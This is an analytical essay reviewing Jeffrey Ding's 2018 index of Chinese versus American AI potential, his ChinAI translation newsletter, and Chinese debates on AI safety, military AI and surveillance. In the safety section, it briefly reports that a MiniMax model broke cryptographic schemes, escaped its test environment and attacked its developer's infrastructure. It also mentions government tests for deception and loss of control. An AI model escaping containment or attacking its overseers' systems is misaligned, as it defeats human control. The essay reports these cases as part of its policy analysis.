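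The funding figures also cover only two companies in each country. After checking them, Ding concluded that they were probably the total each company had raised since its founding, although his table dates them to 2017. With so few companies, one deal could change the result. By a new calculation from his figures, a single US$100 million investment in a Chinese FPGA maker would have raised China's score from 17.1 to 19.2 and lowered America's from 32.5 to 31.6.

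Replacing FPGAs with GPUs in the index would have widened the hardware gap, but it could not have lowered China's overall score by much, because hardware contributes only 1.45 of China's 17.1 points. With no hardware at all, China would still have scored 15.7. Any simple average has this weakness, since a country can make up for having almost no chips by having more phones or start-ups. In practice, a developer without chips can't train a model, however much data it has. Ding described chips as a potential bottleneck for China, but his formula doesn't account for this.

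### Researchers and papers

The figures for AI experts come from a report by Tencent's research institute and the data company IT Juzi, which counted employees of AI companies. Ding noted that other studies instead counted people who had published conference papers or people on job sites. Half of the research driver therefore partly measures the commercial sector, which already has its own driver. The OECD calls this double counting, and it gives the commercial sector more influence than its nominal quarter of the index.

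A count of employees also doesn't measure how good they are. Ding reported that nearly half of American AI researchers had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of Chinese ones. If those proportions apply to the people in his table, the United States had about 39,000 experienced researchers and China about 9,800. China would then have a quarter of the American number, not half as in the index. Ding acknowledged that he could not quantify "genius talents", but he did have figures for experience, at least for these two countries.

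Ding's conference figures stop at 2015, and he warned that they might not reflect the current state of research because the field was changing so fast. Newer evidence suggests he was right. Quartz's *China is the rising artificial intelligence power* reports that 23 percent of authors at the 2017 AAAI conference were Chinese and 34 percent American, while Ding put the American share at 48.4 percent. Some of that difference comes from the method of counting, since the study behind the article puts the American share for 2012 at 41 percent and Ding's source puts it at 49. But the American share fell by seven points between 2012 and 2017 within that study, so some of the difference reflects a real decline.

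Ding had also seen a warning sign in an article in *The Atlantic*, which his report cites for a different point. According to the summary in The China Project's *Chinese artificial intelligence* (2017), the article reported that researchers in China and the United States had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted in 2017.

China was further behind in AI research on more selective measures. The Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* reports that the United States produced 29 percent of the most-cited tenth of AI papers in 2018, and China 26.5 percent. MacroPolo's *The Talent* examines the roughly 1 percent of submissions chosen for talks at NIPS, the field's most prestigious conference, and finds few authors who worked at Chinese institutions. Many of the researchers behind those papers had earned their first degrees in China and then moved abroad. Ding, like most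 people who count papers, counted researchers by where they worked.

Researchers in China gave 104 presentations at the same conference, AAAI, in 2014 and 138 in 2015, an increase of a third, but their share fell from 21.9 to 20.5 percent because the conference grew even faster. Every measure in the index is a share of a world total, so if all countries doubled their AI research in a year, no score would change. Shares suit a study of relative power, but they don't measure how quickly China was improving. They also make AI look like a contest in which one country can gain only if another loses. Ding objected to that view, pointing out that American companies sold chips to China and that researchers from the two countries wrote papers together.

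### Money

Ding found two estimates of China's share of world investment in AI companies, one five times the other. The Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research body, put China's share at 6.6 percent and the United States' at 43.4 percent. The report by Tencent and IT Juzi put them at 33.18 and 51.10 percent. Ding used the Wuzhen figures in the index and mentioned the others in his text, noting that the years they covered were unclear. That was a fair reason to prefer the Wuzhen figures, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

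He balanced them with figures on start-up funding from the research firm CB Insights, which were unusually favourable to China. China's share of world funding for AI start-ups had jumped from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. With the 2016 share, it would have scored only 14. One good year for investors does not increase a country's ability to develop AI by a fifth, so this measure probably reflects the state of the market more than the strength of Chinese AI. Elsewhere in the report, Ding himself warned of speculative booms.

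### How firm is "about half"?

The table below changes one choice at a time. The first row gives Ding's own result, and the others are new calculations, mostly from figures in his report.

| Change to the index | China | United States | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53% |
| Leave out data | 16.2 | 41.5 | 39% |
| Leave out hardware | 20.9 | 28.0 | 75% |
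| Use the Tencent and IT Juzi figures for 2012–2016 investment | 19.3 | 33.2 | 58% |
| Use the 2017 AAAI figures | 17.4 | 30.7 | 57% |
| Count chip plants instead of chip sales | 17.8 | 28.5 | 62% |
| Add supercomputers to hardware | 19.3 | 31.5 | 61% |
| Add company acquisitions to the commercial sector | 15.7 | 35.2 | 45% |
| Use a geometric mean of the four drivers | 15.0 | 25.0 | 60% |

China scores below the United States in every row, but the size of the gap is much less certain. It depends most on data and hardware, the two drivers where the countries differ most. China's score falls to 39 percent of America's if data, the only driver on which China leads, is left out, and rises to 75 percent if hardware is left out instead.

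Two of the rows use evidence that Ding discussed but left out of the index. In June 2017, China had 31.8 percent of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 33.6 percent. Ding excluded supercomputers because nobody had shown that they helped AI much, which was a sound decision at the time. He also counted 79 purchases of AI companies between 2012 and July 2017, and including them would have lowered China's score, because American companies made 66 and Chinese companies made 3.

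A geometric mean multiplies the four driver scores together and takes the fourth root, instead of adding them and dividing by four. A very low score on one driver then pulls down the total more than it would in an ordinary average, so the OECD recommends this method when strength in one area should not fully make up for weakness in another. Although China's weakness is in chips, which are hard to do without, the change lowers the American total more, because the American score for data (5.5) is even lower than China's score for hardware (5.8). If each country were only as strong as its weakest driver, China would be slightly ahead. That is very hard to believe, because it would require the United States, which had Google and Facebook, to have been as short of data in 2018 as China was of chips. The geometric mean is a better formula for AI than an ordinary average, but it can't give a sensible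 answer until someone replaces the phone figures.

Changing several choices at once can move the result further. If the index includes supercomputers and chip plants and uses the newer conference figures and the higher investment estimate, China reaches about 80 percent of the American score. It falls to 32 percent if data is left out and acquisitions are added. "About half" is a reasonable middle estimate, but Ding could also have written "about a third" using his own figures, or come close to "four-fifths" using a few other published numbers. He told readers that the specific numbers mattered less than their relative sizes, but the relative size is also uncertain here, and the only secure result is that the United States scores higher.

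There is no sign that Ding arranged the figures to produce a low estimate of Chinese strength, though his colleagues had reasons to welcome one. He chose the lower estimate of Chinese investment and left out supercomputers, which reduced China's score. He also used the number of phone users as a proxy for all data and took start-up figures from China's best year, which raised it.

### Potential and capability

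The index is named for AI potential, but Ding usually described the result as a measure of capabilities. On GovAI's website, the summary of Ding's report uses both terms in one sentence, describing a new index of "AI potential" that benchmarks China's "current AI capabilities". But a country's potential consists of the chips, data, people and money it could use to develop AI, whereas its capability is how well its AI systems perform tasks such as transcribing speech.

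None of the eight measures involves testing an AI system. Some count outputs, such as conference presentations and chip sales, but these are still inputs to the systems that people eventually use. Under the OECD handbook, an index's measures, whether of inputs or outputs, should match what the index is supposed to describe. Subject to all the uncertainty in the table, Ding's figures therefore support the statement that China had about half of America's resources for AI, but they do not directly support his statement that it had half of America's capabilities.

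A country can have resources that it fails to use. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, cites reports that as much as 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was idle in early 2025. A country can also produce an excellent model without being strong in everything else. Haag argues that DeepSeek's success was little evidence of China's strength in chips, investment or use of AI across the economy. Deciding what to measure is a similar problem for other composite indexes, and the four that Haag compares rank China anywhere from 2nd to 30th.

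The difference already mattered in 2018, because Chinese officials' claim to lead the world in speech and image recognition was about capability and could not be tested with an index of resources. A company working on a single application needs only a small part of a country's engineers and chips, so China could have led in speech recognition while scoring 17 out of 100 overall.

Ding also reported that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce the world's most advanced algorithms. If so, China could stay close behind the United States with fewer researchers and less money, because it could copy much of what the Americans had paid to discover. With half the resources, it might then be a few months or several years behind, depending on how easy each advance was to copy and whether China could get the chips to run it. Dafoe worried that laboratories would be tempted to skip safety measures.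 A laboratory facing that temptation needs to know how soon its rivals could match its best system, which the AIPI does not measure.

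## The ChinAI newsletter and evidence from translation

Many people close to Chinese companies write publicly about their industry. Since 2018 Ding has translated their articles in ChinAI, a free newsletter that reached its 360th issue in May 2026. These writers know what a company's engineers work on, which an index can't show by counting the engineers.

The newsletter grew out of Ding's research for the 2018 report. In the McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalled coming across Chinese texts that few Western analysts had read, including the 500-page book by Tencent and CAICT. He translated parts of the book and emailed them to colleagues. They liked the translations, so he began sending a weekly email, which he later turned into the newsletter.

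The think tank MacroPolo also used the name ChinAI for an online guide to China's AI data, talent, companies and local plans. The guide was separate from Ding's newsletter, but MacroPolo's staff thanked him in their *Methodology* for his "support and involvement".

### Who reads whom

In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding describes the project as a bet that, on many questions about Chinese AI, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", writing in Chinese. Most Western researchers can't read their work, while most Chinese researchers can read English.

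According to Ding (2019), in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Chinese science and technology outlets also translated and analysed big Western developments within a day or two, whether a breakthrough at DeepMind or OpenAI or an opinion piece by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Hardly anyone did the same for Chinese developments.

A more recent profile, *Topology of "China AI"*, describes an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who reads X every morning, debates on the English-language forum LessWrong and uses more English at work than he did as a student in California. He leads an open-source project and agreed to meet visiting American writers, so he is probably more outward-looking than most of his colleagues.

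People who can read English can still have an inaccurate picture of America. In April 2025, ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* presented a commentary by the editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, which Ding considers an influential platform for liberal intellectuals. The editors accused right-wing investors in Silicon Valley of playing up rivalry with China to win export controls and deregulation, and praised DeepSeek as the product of a more humane, socialist approach.

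Ding thought some of their comparisons "overly crude". American critics have also argued that companies profit from fear of China, so the first charge is not far-fetched. But crediting socialism for a company that grew out of a hedge fund is odd. Chinese readers can also misread American writing, even though they have much better access to it than Americans have to Chinese writing.

### How an issue is made

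Ding looks for material in outlets he follows regularly. He told Costigan (2020), in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*, that about half of his translations came from new science and technology outlets that publish mostly through WeChat. He now relies less on official documents. In ChinAI's *New-type AI Storage Research Report* (April 2025), he wrote that the newsletter "used to be built on white papers and research reports", but that he had not worked through one for 14 months.

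In every seventh or eighth issue he lists ten recent articles, and readers vote on which he should translate next. Votes from paying subscribers count more. The ten candidates in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from July 2026, included a safety test by CAICT, an essay on why young AI researchers were returning to large companies, and a discussion of why people stop using companion robots. CAICT was the only government body among the ten sources. ChinAI is therefore mainly a guide to what Chinese journalists and commentators write about the industry, and only occasionally to what the state has published.

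A typical issue explains where the text comes from, quotes or summarises its main points, adds Ding's own opinion and recommends other reading. The full translation is in a public Google document where anyone can comment. Ding calls his translations "informal and unofficial" in the notice above his translation of Anne's *In the AI era, is translation already dead?* (2024), and names the original source. CSET works more formally, and used a translation company and a named editor for its translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018). This process is safer when the exact wording of a rule or standard matters, but few institutions would use it for an article about companion robots.

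At first Ding did most of the work himself, sometimes translating 10,000 words a week. In late 2019, he wrote in ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) that severe neck pain the year before had made him realise he had to rely on contributors. Readers who can afford it pay a voluntary subscription, which helps pay the contributors, but everyone gets the same issues. More than 100 people were paying by late 2019, and the newsletter directory Reletter's *ChinAI Newsletter* put the number in the "hundreds" in mid-2026. Ding, now an assistant professor at George Washington University, had published 353 issues by the newsletter's eighth anniversary, or about 44 a year.

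### Five lessons from the first year

In April 2019, after 48 issues, Ding summed up what he had learned in *MIT Technology Review*:

1. Chinese- and English-speaking AI researchers have an unequal understanding of each other's work.
2. Westerners have an exaggerated view of China's AI capabilities.
3. The Chinese government sees AI as a tool for governing society, which makes public security a large market for it.
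4. AI research has gained a great deal from collaboration between China and the United States.
5. Chinese people care about the ethics of AI, including privacy.

The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* predicted that all but the fourth would remain true through 2019. The US government was considering export controls on emerging technologies, and the *Financial Times* had just reported that researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had written three papers with a Chinese military university. These events threatened future collaboration but did not weaken Ding's point about past collaboration. The laboratory had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, more than 500 of whom were working at large Chinese technology companies.

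Ding supported the second lesson with two Chinese articles. Li Guofei, a respected investment writer, had interviewed people inside Tencent while Western media were claiming that Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Li reported that Tencent's departments treated customer data as their "private property". The department that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms, for example, had no access to the WeChat team's data. Tencent's user profiles were therefore imprecise, and the company had "pitifully few" engineers who worked only on improving algorithms.

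Ding's own index used mobile phones as its proxy for data, so if Tencent could not combine the data it already held, China's score for data overstated what Chinese developers could use. MacroPolo added that Tencent could not see some of the data from services inside WeChat, because it belonged to the outside companies that ran them. MacroPolo left open whether the unused data was a sign of incompetence or "a vast untapped resource".

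The other article, "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI", appeared on the Chinese platform Huxiu. Its writer complained that few Chinese companies made the chips and basic software that everyone else's products depended on.

The two critical articles show that reporters who compared spending had missed problems that Chinese investors could already read about, but two articles are not enough to establish Ding's claim that Westerners "consistently overinflate" Chinese AI. To judge whether Tencent was weaker than its American rivals, we would also need to know how well departments at Google or Facebook shared data, since large companies everywhere have trouble with that.

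### Institutes, factories and "China's Palantir"

Several later issues discussed the belief that state money and official backing were making Chinese AI strong. The 2019 conference dispatch covered the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city had set up a year earlier with support from the science ministry. An anonymous contributor attended and took notes. In one speech, the dean of the academy's research institute said it had released the world's largest dataset for training programs to detect objects in images.

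Ding looked up the paper that introduced the dataset and found that it came from the facial-recognition company Megvii, whose chief scientist had supervised it. The paper acknowledged the academy as one of three public funders. Ding suspected that the academy's contribution was mostly public relations. He was more impressed by a laboratory in Shenzhen that gave universities and smaller companies access to computing power. By 2024 the academy was prominent enough for Premier Li Qiang to visit, as ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* mentions, though his visit is weak evidence of the quality of its research.

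Companies with official backing also differ from one another. ChinAI's *Cloudwalk* introduces an article about a computer-vision start-up that had just raised RMB 1.8 billion, much of it from state funds. The article described Cloudwalk as unlike the other members of the "national team", and Ding took this as evidence that the label covered companies with very different ties to the state.

Ding also translated an article about using cameras and machine learning to find defects in knives on a production line. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1 percent, while the rate for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland could be as low as 0.2 or 0.3 percent. He called this use of machine learning "unsexy AI" and thought it as important as facial recognition, which got far more attention abroad. The higher defect rate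 suggests that Chinese factories had much to gain from AI, but it is not evidence that they were using it.

ChinAI's coverage of MiningLamp offers a rare chance to follow one claim for eight years. MiningLamp sold data-analysis software to police departments and was known as "China's Palantir", after the American company that built its business on software for the military, intelligence agencies and police. Ding wrote about MiningLamp in his tenth issue, in May 2018. A South China Morning Post headline the following year, *Chinese data mining firm MiningLamp, now a national AI champion*, suggested that the company had made good progress.

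In March 2026 Ding returned to the subject in ChinAI's *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (2026), which presents a long article by Jiamin Zhang of the technology outlet Leiphone. Chinese companies were still trying to copy Palantir, and Ding judged the gap "still very very wide". Palantir sends engineers to work alongside its customers and then turns what they learn into standard products. People in the industry gave Zhang several reasons why this was hard to do in China:

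- Chinese companies' data systems are less uniform than Western ones. Menglin Li, a vice-president at MiningLamp, said that its staff had to start each job by working out how the client's old systems had been built.
- Customers won't pay for the work. Zhang Chi, who had more than 20 years in the industry, said that no Chinese company would sign a US$1 billion contract that consisted mostly of consulting and on-site work.
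- Cooperation with the military is difficult, despite an official policy of combining civilian and military technology. Li said that Palantir's employees served in the US military as commissioned officers, which was "almost unimaginable in China".

Li has a commercial reason to blame customers for MiningLamp's difficulties. Li is also a less reliable source on how the US military works than on the state of Chinese clients' computers. Ding suggested in a footnote that Li's remark about officers might refer to a single Palantir executive who had received a rank in the Army Reserve.

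In early 2025 the testing organisation SuperCLUE compared third-party platforms hosting DeepSeek's open-weight model R1. Three international platforms did better than two Chinese ones, according to Finadium's *DeepSeek-R1 stability on 3rd party platforms*, which summarises Ding's translation. Ding argued that the United States might therefore benefit more from R1 than China would. The test was preliminary and covered too few platforms to settle that, but it suggests that the country that makes an open-weight model may not be the one that runs it best.

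### How far translated articles can be trusted

Articles of this kind include details that government plans leave out. The State Council admitted weaknesses in 2017, but it did not mention a quarrel over data between two departments at Tencent. Trade journalists and investors have reason to report such things because their Chinese readers work with these companies or invest in them. Their articles are most useful for explaining why a company is struggling, and much less useful for estimating how many companies have the same problem.

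The choice of articles is a bigger weakness than the quality of the translation. Anyone who reads Chinese can check a translation against the original, but they can't see every article Ding passed over. He had already published a low estimate of Chinese capabilities when he started the newsletter, so he may have been more likely to notice articles that supported it. Reader votes don't correct for this, because people vote for what is entertaining. The polemic from *Beijing Cultural Review*, for example, won by the widest margin in almost 20 rounds.

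Still, not all the articles Ding chooses play down Chinese AI. His April 2026 issue on DeepSeek's V4 model included a translation titled "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". In ChinAI that July, he rejected reports that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Zhipu, had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. He also reported that a less likely company, Meituan, had done so with a trillion-parameter model, using 50,000 chips.

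Censorship distorts the evidence, and choosing different articles to translate cannot correct for it. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that China had "very robust discussions" of privacy, but that they were about abuse of data by companies rather than by the government. This could mean that people cared only about companies, or that they were afraid to criticise the state. Some criticism does get published, and it is good evidence that someone objects. In May 2026, for example, Ding translated a piece about cameras in university classrooms titled "Under the Camera's Gaze, I Changed from a University Lecturer into a 'Performer'". But because of censorship, a lack of published complaints is poor evidence that nobody objects.

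Public writing is also an uncertain guide to what officials decide. ChinAI published part of a lecture on AI that the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave to the standing committee of China's legislature, and DigiChina later released the whole text in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). The text doesn't show what the legislators thought of the lecture.

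Two months after Ding's second issue on Palantir, the head of China's National Data Administration and all four deputies attended a lecture on what the country's data industry could learn from the company, according to Trivium China's *NDA studies Palantir for China's data playbook* (2026). Leiphone had evidently picked a subject officials cared about, though nothing suggests its article prompted the lecture.

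Private conversations can fill some of these gaps, because people may say things over dinner that they would not publish. *Eight Days in China* (White 2026) draws on meetings and meals with founders, researchers and investors in three Chinese cities. But readers can't check what these people said the way they can check Ding's translations against the originals he links to.

### What is left for a translator to do

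Software can now translate a Chinese article in seconds, and in 2024 Ding considered what that meant for translators. He chose an article by Anne, who translates from English into Chinese. She had seen someone argue online that growing up with two languages delays children's speech, citing a paper that found "limited evidence" for this. The person took the phrase to mean there was some evidence, and Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated it that way. Anne thought it meant there was too little reliable evidence to support the conclusion.

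Anne's own reading of the phrase is debatable, since scientists also use it for evidence that is weak but real. A careful translator would point out the ambiguity, which matters a great deal if the sentence is about the risks of a technology. Her tests are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because models have improved greatly since early 2024. Even then, she found ChatGPT useful to consult when she understood an English sentence but could not think of a natural way to put it in Chinese.

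She compared machine translation to McDonald's and the best human translators to chefs at three-star restaurants. Ding replied in ChinAI that his own work was more like a bowl of noodles from a tiny neighbourhood restaurant with loyal regulars. Polished prose was never what he offered, so better software threatens him less than it does a literary translator.

Finding the right article is harder than translating it. Much of the Chinese internet is inside large apps closed off from the rest of the web, and a translation tool doesn't help someone who doesn't know an article exists. Ding also tells readers what kind of outlet each text comes from, and says when he doesn't know an outlet well. AI agents can increasingly do this work too, including checks like the one he made on the Beijing academy's dataset. But someone still has to suspect that the dean's claim needs checking, and Ding has eight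 years of practice at recognizing such claims.

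## Chinese debates on safety, military use and surveillance

Ding called it a myth that China had little or no discussion of AI ethics and safety, but the only numbers he gave on the subject came close to supporting the myth:

- One of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference in California, which produced a well-known list of principles for safe AI, worked at a Chinese institution. That was Andrew Ng, who had left Baidu by the time Ding wrote.
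- The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks, had funded 37 AI safety researchers. None of their research took place at a Chinese institution.
- Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

All three counts come from the activities of one American organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which also ran the conference. They show that few people in China dealt with the institute, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers were saying to each other in Chinese. Ding concluded only that China had "a low level of engagement" with Western institutions on AI safety.

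His evidence on the other side came mostly from Chinese texts. A chapter of the 2017 book by Tencent and CAICT discusses the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "controlling spells" for AI, probably an allusion to the incantation that restrains the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*. A wide range of Chinese researchers were helping to translate *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE. CAICT launched the 2017 book with a seminar on law, and the Supreme People's Court sent representatives. The dean of Tsinghua University's law school said there that people should embrace AI and not worry about it too much, while the head of a communications law institute wanted scholars to deal with the problems in advance.

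The book's authors also wanted China to lead on AI ethics and legislation, where it had been a follower. Ding saw the same ambition in technical standards. A new international committee on AI had a chair from the Chinese company Huawei and was to hold its first meeting in Beijing, and both choices had been "hotly contested".

Ding called the debate "emerging", which implies growth, but he had no earlier period to compare it with. His evidence showed only that a few well-placed people were taking part.

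### The debate grows

Later in 2018 Ding devoted an issue of his newsletter, *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, to an essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on taking superintelligence seriously. He also translated an article by Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who leads one of China's top AI teams. Zhou argued that researchers should not even touch strong AI, meaning AI with humanlike general abilities. The article appeared in a publication of the China Computer Federation, so he was addressing the people who might build such AI.

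In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Ding still described Chinese discussion of long-term risk as less "robust and deep" than Western discussion. He and a co-author had just reviewed some 20 Chinese language models. About half came with a discussion of ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias, fairness and toxic content. Ding thought the concern with bias had largely spread from Western organisations. By then it was fairly normal for Chinese laboratories to write about ethics, but few wrote about the dangers that had led the Oxford group to study China.

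The Chinese public may have taken existential risk from AI seriously before the laboratories did. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report that most participants in a Chinese survey expected strong AI to pose such a risk.

Research on the subject has grown quickly since then. Much of the evidence comes from Concordia AI, founded by Brian Tse, who had advised Ding on the 2018 report. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, many of them from 11 research groups. The monthly count was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI exists to promote this work and so has reason to look for it, and AI papers of every kind have multiplied, but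 better counting is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold rise in two years.

The isolation that Ding measured has also lessened. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes a meeting of safety researchers in China where presenters cited earlier work by Western groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute as inspiration. The debate that Ding described as emerging in 2018 has since developed.

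### What the state means by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes human control or of a forged video that embarrasses a leader. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, SCSP (2026), an American think tank concerned with technological competition, takes the essay as evidence that the main Chinese argument is between control and speed, whereas Americans argue about safety and speed. SCSP finds a community in China that works on frontier risks, but thinks it has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

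That month China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering" a proposal to slow frontier AI development from Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic. Weeks later Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. The Chinese and American governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.

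In its 2017 plan, the State Council promised that by 2025 China would have "initially established" AI laws and regulations, ethical norms, and a capacity to assess and control AI security. Binding rules now cover recommendation algorithms, generative AI, the labelling of synthetic content and, since 2026, AI companions. Children may not use AI companions, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it is at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Developers owe users more care as their systems become more autonomous.

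China still has no comprehensive AI law. Two groups of legal scholars have been drafting one, and in spring 2026 both called for rules on extreme risks such as loss of control. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, found it unclear whether the state would ever pass such a law. The internet regulator has preferred to oversee the AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 and now in its third version, which covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the framework is not binding, though it may preview later standards and regulations.

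"Initially established" is vague enough, like the definition of "core" industry, for officials to say they met the target. They would have a good case on content and consumer protection, but China has mostly issued advice on the catastrophic risks in Dafoe's agenda.

### Government tests and company silence

The government institute CAICT now tests models for safety. Its first tests, in April 2024, had categories called "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update a year later covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and Ding concluded in ChinAI that the tests were shrinking. In March 2026 he corrected himself there, because he had missed CAICT's detailed assessment of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT had rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It also reported that one Chinese reasoning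 model from 2025 produced 200 percent more harmful content when users tried to trick it. Most of its published results leave out the models' names, so customers can't use them to avoid dangerous models.

CAICT expanded the tests again in February 2026, adding deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI called this the most comprehensive overhaul so far, but the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. CAICT had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT thinks Chinese tests focus more than foreign ones on whether models comply with domestic laws and values. Companies are tested only if they sign up. In an interview that Ding recommended to his readers, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers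 attack a model to find its weaknesses, and mainly relies on researchers to behave ethically and report problems.

Few companies publish their own safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

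The 3.6 percent is far below the "about half" that Ding found in 2023, but the two studies counted different things. Ding looked at some 20 large models and accepted a written discussion of ethics, while SemiAnalysis looked at hundreds of releases and required a test result for a specific model. A company can write about bias without testing for it. It can also test without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did when it evaluated its models for frontier risks. The 3.6 percent would also be easier to interpret alongside the same count for American companies.

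SCSP suggests that developers are silent because they worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which can put them out of business, than about a distant catastrophe. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why some companies have recently begun to say more. In August 2026, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described a staged release of Zhipu's model GLM-5.3 and the company's large investment in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. By October, ByteDance had a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

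In early December DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax held back some abilities of its M4 model, which had broken published cryptographic schemes and found ways out of its test environment. Ma writes for *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible. But MiniMax also reported that its own model had attacked its infrastructure, and a company gains little from inventing such an incident.

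It was fair to call Chinese laboratories quiet about extreme risk for most of the period, but that description is becoming less accurate. More capable models probably explain some of the change, since a company whose model can break into the company's own systems has direct evidence of the danger.

### Military AI

Ding claimed less about military AI. He found strong rhetoric but "limited" material evidence. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" But Ding found that the People's Liberation Army had no agreed view of how AI would change war. Much of the Chinese academic writing on the subject was speculative, and most of it discussed the American agency DARPA.

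The Chinese army was investing in drone swarms and "intelligentized" missiles. Ding thought these could serve limited, defensive aims, such as countering American superiority in the western Pacific and protecting China's nuclear deterrent. He also wrote that they could challenge the American military presence in the region, so American commanders might not see them as defensive.

China settled part of the doctrine soon afterwards, when its 2019 defence white paper made "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the armed forces, a formal objective. Outsiders can't infer from this which weapons work or how fast the army can absorb them. SCSP found little argument for restraint in the army's public doctrine. At the United Nations, however, Chinese representatives have urged caution with military AI to avoid miscalculation and arms races, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response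 to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The army's stated objective deserves more weight, because diplomats can urge caution without giving up any weapon.

### Surveillance and social credit

Ding had more evidence on surveillance, because the State Council openly wrote that AI would be "irreplaceable" in keeping society stable. Shanghai was testing a system that checked evidence in criminal cases. The police were reportedly building the world's largest face database and experimenting with surveillance in Xinjiang. Ding also noted official praise for predictive policing and thought AI might help censors find patterns in huge numbers of messages.

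Later evidence mostly supports him. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes plans across China to feed street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and social services reports into models that warn the police of trouble. Patents and proposals show what institutions hope to build, and some of it may never work. A leak from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet filter, is better evidence because the company did not choose to publish it. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) uses the leak to argue for stricter export controls, but says only that it shows how China "may be" putting predictive surveillance into practice.

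Censorship now also affects the models themselves, a subject Ding did not discuss in 2018. Leading Chinese chatbots refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeat the official line, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

State surveillance has met some resistance. The Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro, and many people objected to keeping the health codes on their phones as pandemic controls ended. Ding cited the codes in 2023 as a case where surveillance had shrunk.

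The 2018 report's account of social credit has held up worst. Ding placed social credit at the centre of AI-enabled social control and described a planned system that would constantly monitor every citizen and give each a trust score affecting mortgages, jobs and children's schools. No such national score has appeared. China has mainly built a collection of government records and blacklists, such as lists of people who ignore court judgments. Much of it concerns companies, and it makes little use of AI. Ding did add that the system was at an early stage and that privacy law might stop parts of it. He took the description of the score from a 2017 article in *Wired*, although he also cited a MERICS study whose title began "Central Planning, Local Experiments".

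## The 2019 testimony and the work's influence in the West

On 7 June 2019, fifteen months after his report came out, Ding testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The commission was collecting material for its annual report, so he had a direct route to lawmakers. The transcript, *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), shows that he shared the panel with Helen Toner, his former Oxford colleague, and Elsa Kania, one of the two analysts who had accused China of using America's own AI plan.

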